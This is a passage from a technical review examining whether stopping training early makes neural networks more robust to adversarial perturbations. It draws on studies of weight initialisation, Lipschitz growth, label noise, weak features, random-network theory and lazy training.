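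If the attacks poisoned the training graph, the late fall in accuracy could mean that the network was gradually fitting corrupted data. Stopping early would still help, but for a different reason from the one in the hypothesis.

Edge changes are also a poor match for imperceptible changes to pixels. An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker can't alter it slightly. Papers in Cora have just under four links on average. A 40% budget allows about 2,080 edge changes, each affecting two papers, for an average of about 1.5 changed links per paper. An attacker can concentrate these changes on a few papers. A person comparing the original and altered graphs would easily see the difference.

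### The scale of the initial weights

Ennadir and colleagues also varied the size of the initial weights. With Gaussian weights, a larger variance made the attacks more successful on both graphs, and at budgets of 30% and 40% the difference between settings was between 5 and 15 percentage points. Uniform and orthogonal initial weights gave the same pattern when scaled up. (An orthogonal matrix preserves the lengths of vectors, so multiplying it by a constant sets its norm directly.)

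Further runs used two graph networks with built-in defences. The choice of initial weights made little difference to these networks on Cora but a clear difference on CiteSeer and a third dataset, ACM. So training does not always erase the influence of the initial weights, and stopping sooner gives it less time to do so.

The largest effect came from a fully connected network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Four ways of choosing the initial weights gave similar clean accuracy, but under PGD with ε = 0.1 the best and worst differed by around 60 percentage points. (The abstract gives a figure of up to 50%.)

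The paper does not name the norm used for the attack, so its severity is hard to judge. If 0.1 is an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change all 784 pixels by that amount, which gives an ℓ2 size of 2.8. If 0.1 is an ℓ2 budget, the ℓ2 size is 28 times smaller. The step size was also 0.1, so a single step could use the entire budget. Ennadir and colleagues used the same settings for every network and relied on PGD alone for this comparison, so gradient masking may account for some of the gap. The experiment compares starting weights rather than stopping times, so it gives no direct evidence that an image classifier becomes more fragile with each epoch.

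### Measured growth in image networks and related tasks

Khromov and Singh measured sensitivity directly, by calculating the gradient of the network's outputs at every training example and taking the largest. This gives a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. One of their networks had a single hidden layer of 256 units and trained on MNIST1D, a synthetic dataset of 4,000 training examples with 40 numbers each. In one run, the largest gradient grew as follows:

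| Epoch | Largest output gradient at a training example |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 |
| 5,000 | 7.97 |
| 10,000 | 9.93 |
| 50,000 | 19.39 |

Averaged over four runs, the largest gradient had grown 63-fold by the end of training, after 83,000 epochs. In a network with 65,536 hidden units, it grew 40-fold. After the initial rise, doubling the number of epochs increased the largest gradient by about 38% in the smaller network and about 22% in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

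The gradient also kept growing late in the training of ResNet50 on ImageNet, although Khromov and Singh estimated that trend from only four checkpoints between epochs 60 and 90. They also report growth in a vision transformer, based on a single run.

A lower limit could miss much steeper places between the training examples. Khromov and Singh checked this by measuring the 256-unit network's gradients at about a million extra points, most of them mixtures of two examples. The largest gradient there was much closer to the lower limit than to the product of norms. They also trained a classifier with only two inputs so they could search the whole input region. Its largest gradient was 136 at the training points and 144 anywhere in the region, while the product of norms was 389. The steepest places were near the decision boundary.

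Attackers can exploit much of this slope. For one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest gradient at a training image was 172, and a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 changed the outputs for at least one image by 141 per unit of perturbation.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, tracked the typical size of the input gradient (its root mean square over the training set) instead of the largest. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 20% of the training labels. They used no weight decay or batch normalisation, either of which could have affected the growth.

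The result depended strongly on width. The smallest networks couldn't fit the training set, and their gradients soon levelled off. Networks barely large enough to fit it took a long time to do so, and their gradients rose throughout. Much larger networks fitted it quickly, and their gradients then rose only slowly.

In Gamba and colleagues' experiments, networks with plenty of spare capacity had the least late growth for early stopping to prevent, which complicates the idea that high capacity makes long training dangerous. Khromov and Singh found a similar dependence on width after training convolutional networks to convergence on CIFAR-10. The largest gradient was 756 in a network of width 10, which had slightly fewer weights than training examples, and 106 in a network of width 40.

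In large networks, weights and input gradients grow mostly while the networks are still learning to fit the data. Stopping training before this growth would keep the input gradients small, but would also leave much of the training set unfitted.

### Whether robust accuracy falls as gradients grow

As in the two-pixel example, a larger output gradient doesn't necessarily bring the decision boundary closer, because the scores may have grown in proportion. Khromov and Singh also found that converting the scores into probabilities made the measured Lipschitz constant much smaller. The conversion doesn't change which class ranks first, so the same classifier can look steep or flat depending on whether researchers measure its scores or its probabilities.

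Khromov and Singh did not track accuracy under attack across epochs, and Gamba and colleagues mainly compared gradients with ordinary test error. Their results show that sensitivity in the Lipschitz sense grows, but not that robust accuracy falls.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes how the Lipschitz constant changes during training as an open problem. It discusses a 2025 framework by Luo and colleagues that uses stochastic differential equations to model how training changes an upper bound on the constant, based on spectral norms. Even an exact model of that bound would not determine robust accuracy, because the bound can be far above the sensitivity that an attacker can exploit.

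Simon-Gabriel and colleagues come closest to linking input gradients to adversarial vulnerability during training, because they tracked both in the same runs on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. They compared the 20 epochs with the lowest test loss against the last 20 epochs. Training beyond the lowest test loss sometimes improved clean accuracy, but it made the networks significantly more vulnerable.

The measure of vulnerability counts changed predictions, so larger scores alone can't explain the increase. Vulnerability stayed almost exactly proportional to the accuracy drop throughout training. At least in these networks, the attacker could change the predictions for more inputs late in training. The early checkpoints were easy to find because choosing them required only the loss on unaltered test images, without running an attack.

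## What is learned late: weak features and wrong labels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their networks became easier to attack late in training. One explanation is that networks learn fragile patterns last, so stopping training early keeps them from learning those patterns. Wrong labels could be one such pattern, because a network can fit them only by memorising individual examples. Another could be weak features, which each predict the label only slightly and which a small input change can reverse. In experiments that tracked wrong labels, networks did fit them late. When networks learn weak features depends on the data, and in the best-known theoretical model of these features, a classifier learns them first.

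### How one wrong label creates a pocket of error

Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". A network that interpolates the training set classifies that photograph as "dog". An attacker can then fool the network on any test photograph of a cat within the budget ε of the mislabelled one, by changing the test photograph into the mislabelled one. A smaller change is usually enough. The network's scores change continuously with the input, so it also classifies images close enough to the mislabelled photograph as "dog".

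Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose that the inputs fall into k equally common clusters of radius ρ, and that all inputs in a cluster belong to the same class. Someone flips each training label with probability η. If the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ (k/η) · log(k/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every cluster contains at least one wrong label. Two points in the same cluster are never more than 2ρ apart, so an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can fool any interpolating classifier on every input. With 100 clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 examples are enough for a probability of 95%.

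A classifier could give the right answer everywhere except at the exact positions of the mislabelled examples. New inputs almost never land on those positions, so its clean accuracy would be 100%, but its robust accuracy would be 0%.

An imperceptible budget requires very small clusters, and covering all photographs of cats would take an astronomical number of clusters and training examples. The theorem assumes only that the classifier interpolates, so it counts only the mislabelled points and not the regions around them. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger guarantee, and shows that wrong labels can do much more damage once the theory accounts for which of the classifiers that fit the data a type of model tends to produce.

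Regression has a similar problem. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) studies models that fit noisy data exactly and still predict well on clean inputs. Fitting the noise makes their adversarial risk grow very large, even when the target function is robust.

### Watching a network fit wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on a simple task. They took one image of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to each pixel. They flipped some of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers. They attacked it using PGD with 400 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255, about a quarter of the pixel range.

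When the pixel noise was weak, the examples of each digit were nearly identical, so the network couldn't separate the mislabelled ones from the rest and didn't memorise the wrong labels. Both clean and adversarial error stayed low. When the noise was strong, the network memorised every wrong label. For some proportions of wrong labels, its adversarial error rose sharply while its clean error stayed close to zero.

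They also plotted the network's internal representations during training. By iteration 20 the network had fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones, and by iteration 160 it had fitted both. It had far fewer adversarial examples at iteration 20 than at iteration 160, when most of them clustered around mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, as the pocket explanation predicts. This directly supports early stopping, although the whole task came from two images.

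On the full MNIST digit set, Sanyal and colleagues replaced a share of the labels with random ones and trained a convolutional network for 60 epochs. Adversarial error again rose sharply with the share of random labels, while clean error rose much more slowly. They compared amounts of label noise rather than stopping times.

They also argue that adversarial training works partly by not fitting wrong labels. When 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images had random labels, a standard network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 images, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels would have been wrong, since one in ten is correct by chance, so the adversarially trained network still fitted nearly 90% of the wrong labels.

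### Interpolation can hurt without wrong labels

Interpolation can be harmful even when all the labels are correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression with exact labels and fewer training examples than input features. Many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest one.

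Suppose there are twice as many features as examples, the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the target weight vector has length 1. The shortest interpolating vector is then half the target vector plus a perpendicular component of length 0.5. The perpendicular component helps fit the training examples but is useless for new inputs. The attacker may only move the input perpendicular to the target vector, so the correct answer never changes, and any change in the prediction comes from the useless component.

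Ridge regression, which approximates early stopping, shrinks the useless component faster than the useful one. Donhauser and colleagues derive an exact formula for the adversarial risk in the limit of many features and examples, and show that some shrinkage is better than none, though the gain can be small. With twice as many features as examples and their budget of 0.4, the formula gives an adversarial risk of 0.766 for the interpolating predictor and 0.746 for the best ridge predictor. With eight times as many features, the interpolating predictor's risk is 1.09, and the best ridge predictor's is only slightly below 1, the risk of predicting zero for every input.

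They also trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish the digits 1 and 3. To remove doubtful labels, they first trained networks of three widths on all the training images of these digits and discarded every image that at least one network needed more than 100 epochs to fit. They then trained on 2,000 of the remaining images. The best robust accuracy during training was clearly higher than the final one. They mention no adversarial perturbations during training, so early stopping appears to have helped under standard training with clean labels.

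The comparison somewhat favours early stopping, because the best value on a fluctuating curve can't be lower than the last one. It also doesn't show whether robust accuracy peaked before clean accuracy. Donhauser and colleagues saw no late decline in either for linear classifiers under standard training. But when there were more features than examples, the attack succeeded on every input, so robust accuracy was already zero and couldn't fall.

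### What stopping before interpolation recovers

If training stops after the network has fitted the correctly labelled examples but before it has memorised the mislabelled ones, the network does not form pockets of wrong predictions around the mislabelled examples. These pockets can have little effect on clean accuracy, because test inputs seldom fall inside them unless someone deliberately perturbs the inputs. Robust accuracy can therefore peak while clean accuracy is still level or rising, as the hypothesis predicts.

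Clean accuracy may rise late because networks also take longer to fit correctly labelled but unusual examples. A photograph of a rare kind of cat is like a mislabelled example in that few other training examples support its label. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks misclassify both kinds of example, as well as test images that closely resemble the unusual ones. An early-stopped network probably has the same problem, because stopping before it fits some wrong labels also prevents it from learning some unusual examples.

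How much robustness early stopping recovers depends on how many labels are wrong and on which examples. Sanyal and colleagues inspected images by hand and found wrong labels in two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. But most experiments use random wrong labels, and *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* reports that these harm robustness more than naturally occurring ones.

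Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that removing every wrong label would not make a standard network robust. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* supports this with theory. It shows that the trade-off between test error and sensitivity arises even with unlimited data, where label noise provably has no effect on the trained network. Some of the vulnerability must therefore come from features the network learns from correctly labelled data.

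### Weak features that come first

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple model of weak features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With 1,000 weak features and η = 0.1, each feature alone predicts the label correctly only about 54% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time because the noise largely cancels out. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. This changes their means from 0.1y to −0.1y, so the average predicts the wrong class almost every time. The strong feature is ±1, so a shift of 0.2 doesn't change its sign.

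A calculation of the first gradient step shows that training doesn't learn the strong feature first and the weak ones later. If it did, stopping early would give roughly the classifier that uses only the strong feature, whose clean and robust accuracy are both 95%.

At zero weights, the logistic loss has the same slope for every example. The first step therefore moves each weight in proportion to the average of its feature times the label. This average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the strong feature and 0.1 for each weak one. With weights (0.9, 0.1, …, 0.1), the score in favour of the correct label is

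±0.9 + 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 + noise = 10 ± 0.9 + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.16. The score is positive 99.96% of the time, which is the clean accuracy. The attack subtracts 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20 through the weak features and another 0.18 through the strong one. The average score falls to about −10, and robust accuracy falls to 0.16%.

Gradient descent learns the weak features first because it responds to their combined effect. Their sum divided by √1,000 is a feature with mean 3.16y and standard deviation 1, which predicts the label much better than the strong feature does. This combined feature also varies more than the strong one, and gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, as in linear regression. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes the same tendency in multilayer linear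 networks, which first learn the combination of inputs that correlates best with the target.

Further training doesn't make this classifier more fragile. The ratio of the strong feature's weight to each weak feature's weight rises from 9 after the first step to about 15 at convergence. Clean accuracy is then 99.97% and robust accuracy is 0.25%, slightly better than at the start. The ratio would have to exceed roughly 125 for the classifier to withstand the attack whenever the strong feature is right, and it never comes close to that during training.

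Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, in this model, no classifier's robust accuracy can exceed 19 times its clean error rate when the budget is at least 2η. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore can't have more than 19% robust accuracy. This limit concerns which classifiers exist, not the order in which training reaches them, so it isn't a reason to stop early, though people sometimes cite it as one. The robust classifier exists in this example, but standard training from zero never passes near it. They prove separately that adversarial training does find it when the weak features are slightly more informative than those here.

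### The same features on a different scale

Dividing every weak feature by 10 reverses the order. Each weak feature then has mean 0.01y and standard deviation 0.1, and is exactly as informative about the label as before, but the attacker needs a budget of only 0.02 to reverse the means.

The first step gives weights proportional to (0.9, 0.01, …, 0.01). The strong feature contributes ±0.9 to the score and the weak features together contribute only about 0.1, so the strong feature determines the classifier's prediction.

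| Standard deviation of weak features | ℓ∞ budget | Clean / robust accuracy after one step | Clean / robust accuracy at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 99.96% / 0.16% | 99.97% / 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 95% / 95% | 99.97% / 0.32% |

Early stopping is an excellent defence in the second row, where the hypothesis is correct, but useless in the first. The two fully trained classifiers have the same clean accuracy and nearly the same robust accuracy, so nobody could tell from the final classifiers whether an earlier checkpoint would have been robust.

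*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* cites earlier research in which networks learned broad, low-frequency structure first, and links later losses of robustness to fine textures. That would make real images more like the second row.

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) model each image as a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a faint, non-robust one, such as fur texture that looks like noise to a person. They train a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every patch, and prove that it mainly learns the faint features under standard training. They also prove that adversarial training suppresses these features and strengthens the robust ones.

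The reason is again that many small contributions add up. While the weights are small, how fast a filter learns a feature depends on the sum of the cubes of that feature's strength over all patches. One patch of strength 5 contributes 125, and 1,000 patches of strength 1 contribute 1,000, so the filter learns the faint feature faster even though each occurrence is five times weaker. Li and Li assume that the faint features have the larger sum. If the robust features had the larger sum, the same reasoning would predict that they are learned first, so the theorem doesn't establish which features are learned first on real images. Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) supported their account of what the two kinds of training learn.

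### Testing the order in trained networks

*Going Further* used transfer to test whether early checkpoints rely more on robust features. If two networks rely on similar features, perturbations computed on one should also fool the other, so the perturbations' success rate on the second network indirectly measures how similar the features are.

The experiments used altered versions of CIFAR-10 from earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues. One version contains mostly robust features, and three contain mostly or only non-robust ones. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 and, at each epoch, used it to attack four other networks, one trained on each altered version. Attacks from the same epoch worked best against all four. If the ResNet-50 had learned robust features before non-robust ones, early checkpoints should have worked best against the network trained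 on mostly robust features, and late ones against the other three.

In the reverse experiment, mentioned earlier, early stopping helped about equally whether the attacking network had trained on robust or non-robust features. If the usual explanation were correct, the attack's success rate should have kept rising as the network trained on non-robust features.

The timing of the peak suggests that it comes from the learning-rate schedule. The best epoch against each of ten networks trained on ordinary images came between 51 and 55 of 150, just after a tenfold cut in the learning rate at epoch 50. When the researchers moved the cut to another epoch, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak. *Going Further* therefore rejects the idea that early stopping helps transfer by favouring robust features.

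This is good evidence against a simple switch from robust to non-robust features during training. It is weaker evidence about the first epochs, because by epoch 50 a network has learned most of what it will learn about CIFAR-10. Transfer can also change for reasons other than shared features. *Going Further* suggests one such reason, the sharpness of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change a little.

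The order may also differ between layers. In the 2026 study of image corruptions, researchers compared a ResNet-18's internal representations of clean and corrupted images throughout training. The shallow layers lost their early stability, while the deeper layers showed no clear trend. If the same holds for adversarial perturbations, researchers may need to ask whether each layer, rather than the whole network, learns robust features first.

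The researchers then froze the shallow layers early and let the rest of the network finish training. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%. They attribute the gain to preserving the early stability.

One of their checks makes that interpretation doubtful. They varied the freezing time for a ResNet-18 from epoch 0 to epoch 40, on a smaller set of classes. Every freezing time beat ordinary training, and earlier freezing was, if anything, slightly better. At epoch 0 the shallow layers still have their random initial weights, so freezing them then can't preserve anything the network has learned. The benefit may instead come from limiting how much the shallow layers learn.

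## Random initial weights: why a barely trained network can be fragile

Stopping early leaves a network closer to its random initial weights. The linear theory doesn't account for those weights because its predictors start from zero. An ordinary network already responds to its input before training, and a small, deliberate input change can usually reverse its answer, whereas no attack can change the answer of the constant classifier. The network's robust accuracy therefore starts low and can decline only after training has raised it.

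### Why untrained networks react strongly to small changes

The simplest case is one output neuron connected directly to d input values. Practitioners usually give the initial weights a variance of about 1/d, which keeps the output at about the same size whatever the value of d. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attacker shifts every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the output, and the d small effects add up to about

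d · ε · 0.8/√d = 0.8 · ε√d

where 0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and moves the output by only about ε.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the input values have variance 1, so the output also has variance 1. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, with 3,072 values, the attacker can move the output by about 0.44, which is enough to change its sign for about a third of inputs. For a 224×224 colour photograph, with 150,528 values, the attacker can move the output by about 3.1, which is enough to change its sign for nearly every input.

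Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that deep ReLU networks show the same √d growth. The gradient with respect to one input value is a sum over all paths from that input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Wider layers create more paths, but standard initialisation also gives smaller weights to neurons with more inputs. The two effects cancel, so the average squared gradient per input value is 1/d, whatever the depth and width of the network. The sum of the absolute gradients, which matters for ℓ∞ attacks, therefore grows as √d.

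The gradient's ℓ2 length doesn't depend on d, but if the change allowed per pixel stays the same, the ℓ2 budget grows as √d, so an ℓ2 attacker gains just as much from larger images.

The proof assumes that each ReLU outputs zero half the time, independently of the weights. It doesn't cover networks such as ResNets, which have residual connections that carry a layer's input past the layer. Smaller initial weights don't protect an untrained network, because rescaling all the weights leaves the decision distance unchanged, as in the two-pixel example.

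### Whether trained networks keep these gradients

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 pixels to 64×64, 128×128 and 256×256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained networks with the same number of weights at each size. After standard training, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and larger images were easier to attack. Clean accuracy was about the same at every size.

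Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information, and a network that averaged the copies would be as robust on the large images as on the originals. The dependence on size therefore comes from the networks and their training, not from the classification task. It could be left over from the initial weights, but training could also produce new gradients that spread over all the pixels.

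They also found that, during training, the average loss gradient fell on the training images but rose on test images. This gap also grew with √d. They suggest that, away from the training examples, networks may return to the gradient properties they had at initialization. If so, training accuracy would be a poor measure of how much of the initial fragility remains on new inputs.

Overconfidence could also explain the gap between training and test gradients, even if nothing remained of the initial weights. As in the two-pixel example, the loss gradient nearly vanishes when a network is confident and right. It stays large when the network is confident and wrong, which happens mainly on test images.

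### Proofs that small perturbations flip random networks

A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation will change the answer, because the gradient could shrink or change direction before the output reaches zero. Several papers rule this out for random networks whose answer is the sign of a single output.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most random weights and most inputs x, following the gradient changes the sign of the output within a Euclidean distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. If x has length √d, the magnitude of the output is at most about √(log d). The proof shows that the gradient stays longer than some constant throughout the neighbourhood of x, even though many neurons are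 switched off. Following the gradient therefore brings the output to zero within a distance proportional to √(log d).

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in wide random networks with one hidden layer. For an input with d dimensions and length √d, the standard deviation of a wide ReLU network's output and the length of its gradient are both about 0.71. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the network is almost linear there. The distance to the decision boundary is therefore close to the absolute output divided by the gradient's length, which averages about 0.8. A CIFAR-10 input has a length of about 55 on this scale, so the perturbation needed to reach the boundary averages about 1.4% of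 the input's length.

Their result for ReLU networks requires more than about d·log²(d) hidden units but fewer than a number that grows roughly as exp(d^0.24). For smooth activation functions, it covers almost any width less than exponential in d. The proofs do not cover ReLU networks about as wide as their input or exponentially wide networks.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the argument to any fixed number of layers, provided that the widths are polynomially related (no width exceeds a fixed power of another). They again show that the network is almost linear in a fairly large region around the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a broader range of activation functions. It proves that, for two-layer networks, the necessary perturbation shrinks toward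 zero relative to the input's length as the input dimension and the width grow. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) covers convolutional networks.

With two equally common classes, a random network classifies about half the inputs correctly. An attacker who can flip almost every answer reduces its robust accuracy to nearly zero, while a constant classifier keeps 50%. R(t) therefore starts near its minimum, so stopping in the first few steps can't be a good defence.

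Daniely and Schacham also attacked trained networks, which had two to eight layers and separated odd from even MNIST digits. They had scaled every image to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation with a length of a few units. This is similar to the scale given by the theory, which is one unit up to logarithmic factors. But the experiment doesn't show whether the random initial weights are the cause, since weak features learned during training could make a network just as fragile.

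### What remains of the initial weights in a linear model

If gradient flow starts from w(0) instead of zero, the weights at time t are

w(t) = (I − exp(−tΣ)) w\* + exp(−tΣ) w(0)

The second term is what remains of the initial weights. It shrinks at the same rate as the learned part grows, so training is slow to remove the initial weights on the low-variance features that early stopping is supposed to keep out of the predictor.

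In the two-feature example, the variances are again 1 and 0.01, the target weights are (1, 5), and the budget is ε = 0.3. The table shows how much the adversarial risk can differ among three starting points.

| Time t | From (0, 0) | From (0, −3) | From (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 4.29 | 3.31 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 2.46 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 1.33 |
| 55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.31 | 0.88 | 1.89 |
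| convergence | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.34 |

When training starts from (0, −3), the weights at t = 3 are (0.95, −2.76). The clean error is 0.605, the attack on the weights adds 0.769, and the interaction between them adds 1.088, for a total of 2.46. The early-stopped predictor is therefore less robust than the fully trained one, although the same stopping time works well when training starts from (0, 0).

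Stopping later helps when training starts from (0, −3). The second weight passes through zero at about t = 47 on its way from −3 to 5, and the risk falls to about 0.55 soon afterwards. From (0, 3), the second weight never passes through zero, and the lowest risk is about 1.27, more than twice the minimum from (0, 0). The rule t = 1/ε² doesn't depend on the starting point. It gives t ≈ 11 here, when the risk from (0, −3) is still about 1.84.

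An initial weight of −3 is unusually large. The earlier example with 10,000 features and a budget of 0.01 gives a better idea of when the initial weights matter. When the weights start at zero, stopping at t = 10,000 gives a risk of about 0.03, compared with about 1 for full training. If the initial weights are random and as large as the target weights, stopping at the same time gives a risk of about 1.2, which is worse than full training. Initial weights with the usual variance of 1/d are a hundred times smaller than the target weights, and the risk stays at about 0.03.

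The initial weights can make an untrained predictor fragile but do little harm after some training. The untrained predictor's output is small, so a small perturbation can flip its prediction. Once training has produced a much larger output, the same change in output may no longer flip the prediction.

If the data don't vary in some direction, training never removes the initial weights in that direction. Deep networks have the same problem in their first layer. Each gradient update to a first-layer neuron's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it can't change the part of those weights that is perpendicular to every training input. For example, some pixels near the edge of MNIST images are black in every training image. The weights attached to them keep their initial values unless something else, such as weight decay, shrinks them. An attacker can exploit these leftover weights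 by brightening those pixels, and neither stopping earlier nor training longer fixes the problem.

### How the initial function adds sensitivity

In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti calculated how much sensitivity comes from the initial weights and how much from learning. Each input x consists of d independent standard Gaussian values, and the correct output is xᵀBx plus a constant. The network has one hidden layer of m units. d and m are large, with a fixed ratio, and the training data are unlimited.

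They measure sensitivity as the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. For small ℓ2 budgets, this determines how far an attacker can move the output on a typical input. They divide this sensitivity by that of the target function, and divide the test error by the error of always predicting zero. A perfect network therefore has an error of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

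The sensitivity and error of a fully trained network with quadratic activations add up to 1 because the network learns the m strongest directions of B and misses the rest. Suppose B has eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1, whose squares are 9, 4 and 1. A network with one hidden unit captures 9/14 of the total, so its sensitivity is 0.64 and its error is 0.36. With two units, the sensitivity is 0.93 and the error is 0.07.

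A similar rule holds when the hidden weights stay random and only the output weights are trained, if the network is much wider than its input. The error is 1 − α² and the sensitivity is α², where α measures how well the random hidden weights match the target. For a network linearised around its initial weights, with the initial function left out, the rule holds when the target treats all input directions alike. It doesn't hold for every target. For example, if the target depends on only one direction and the network has half as many hidden units as inputs, the error is 0.25 and the sensitivity is 0.375.

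The rule is weaker evidence for early stopping than it may seem. A sensitivity of 1 means the network responds to input changes as strongly as the target does, and less sensitive networks in this setting have failed to learn part of the target. In addition, the main theorems compare widths and kinds of training, not stopping times.

Theorem 6.2 covers the linearised network with its initial function added back, which is a model of lazy training. According to the theorem, the initial function doesn't change the average test error, but its sensitivity adds to that of the learned part. A network with larger initial weights could therefore be easier to attack than one that predicts equally well on clean inputs. This fits the graph and digit experiments of Ennadir and colleagues, in which larger initial weights made trained networks more vulnerable.

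However, the theorem's two claims are hard to reconcile. The initial function is a sum of terms zⱼ(x·wⱼ)², and the trainable part is a sum of terms 2(x·wⱼ)(x·aⱼ), where training adjusts the vectors aⱼ. Setting aⱼ = −zⱼwⱼ/2 cancels the initial function exactly, so training to the optimum should remove both the sensitivity and the error it causes. If training leaves the initial function in place, it should generally contribute to both. The paper's simulations agree with the theorem, so the explanation may lie in how the theorem defines the trained part.

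An appendix avoids this difficulty and treats stopping time more directly. Only the output weights are trained, and a ridge penalty stands in for early stopping, as in the linear case. The initial function adds to both error and sensitivity, with the largest effect before training and none once training is complete. The same penalty makes the learned part less sensitive. Stopping earlier therefore limits the sensitivity from learning but keeps more of the sensitivity from the initial weights.

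The scale of the target determines which effect is larger. With quadratic activations, the untrained network's sensitivity is about 1/‖B‖², where ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of B. A wide, fully trained network has a sensitivity of 1. Training therefore raises sensitivity from 0.25 to 1 if ‖B‖² is 4, but lowers it from 4 to 1 if ‖B‖² is 0.25.

### Lazy training keeps the initial fragility

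A network can fit its training data while its weights hardly move. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved that such a network is almost as easy to attack as a random one. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m units, in which each unit's weight vector stays within C₀/√m of its starting point, for a constant C₀. For d-dimensional inputs of length 1, one gradient step on the input, of length about 1/√d, changes the sign of the output.

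The proof compares how much training can change the output and its gradient with respect to the input. The initial output is of order 1, and the small weight changes can shift it by at most C₀. The initial gradient has a length of about √d. For a given input, training switches only about √m of the m hidden units on or off, so most of the gradient remains. An input perturbation of size about 1/√d is therefore still enough to change the output's sign.

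With high probability over the initial weights, every network whose weights stay within the limit has a robust error of at least 90% at a perturbation budget of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for any data distribution on the unit sphere and any training method. Stopping earlier can't avoid this bound, because the earlier weights are within the limit too.

This does not contradict the guarantee that Hou and colleagues proved for early-stopped lazy networks. The proof by Wang and colleagues depends on a large initial input gradient, and the networks Hou and colleagues studied have none because they start with an output of zero for every input.

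The theorem also requires inputs with very many dimensions. The width must be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). For MNIST images, d is 784 pixels, so the lower limit is about 8.8 million and the upper limit is about 140 times the constant. No width satisfies both limits unless the constant is above about 60,000, so the theorem may not apply to images of this size.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested the theorem on MNIST, using images of the digits 0 and 1 at sizes from 25 to 784 pixels. They trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units and stopped training if any unit's weights moved beyond the limit. Every network's clean test error was below 1%. As the theorem predicts, the smallest perturbation that changed a network's output label, relative to the input's length, shrank roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels.

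They then varied C₀ from 10 to 40 in networks with 100,000 hidden units. A higher limit lets training continue for longer if the weights would have crossed the lower one. The input gradients grew with C₀, but the perturbation needed to change a prediction also grew, contrary to the hypothesis. However, the attack took a single step along the gradient, so a stronger attack might have found smaller perturbations in the networks whose weights moved further.

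A separate experiment tested adversarially trained networks with PGD. On 784-pixel images, with a perturbation budget of 0.2 (a fifth of the image vector's length), robust accuracy was zero when the weights were kept close to their starting point. When the weights could move slightly further than 25/√m, some networks withstood the attack on every test image. At least on this easy task, adversarial training made the networks robust only when it moved the weights out of the lazy regime.

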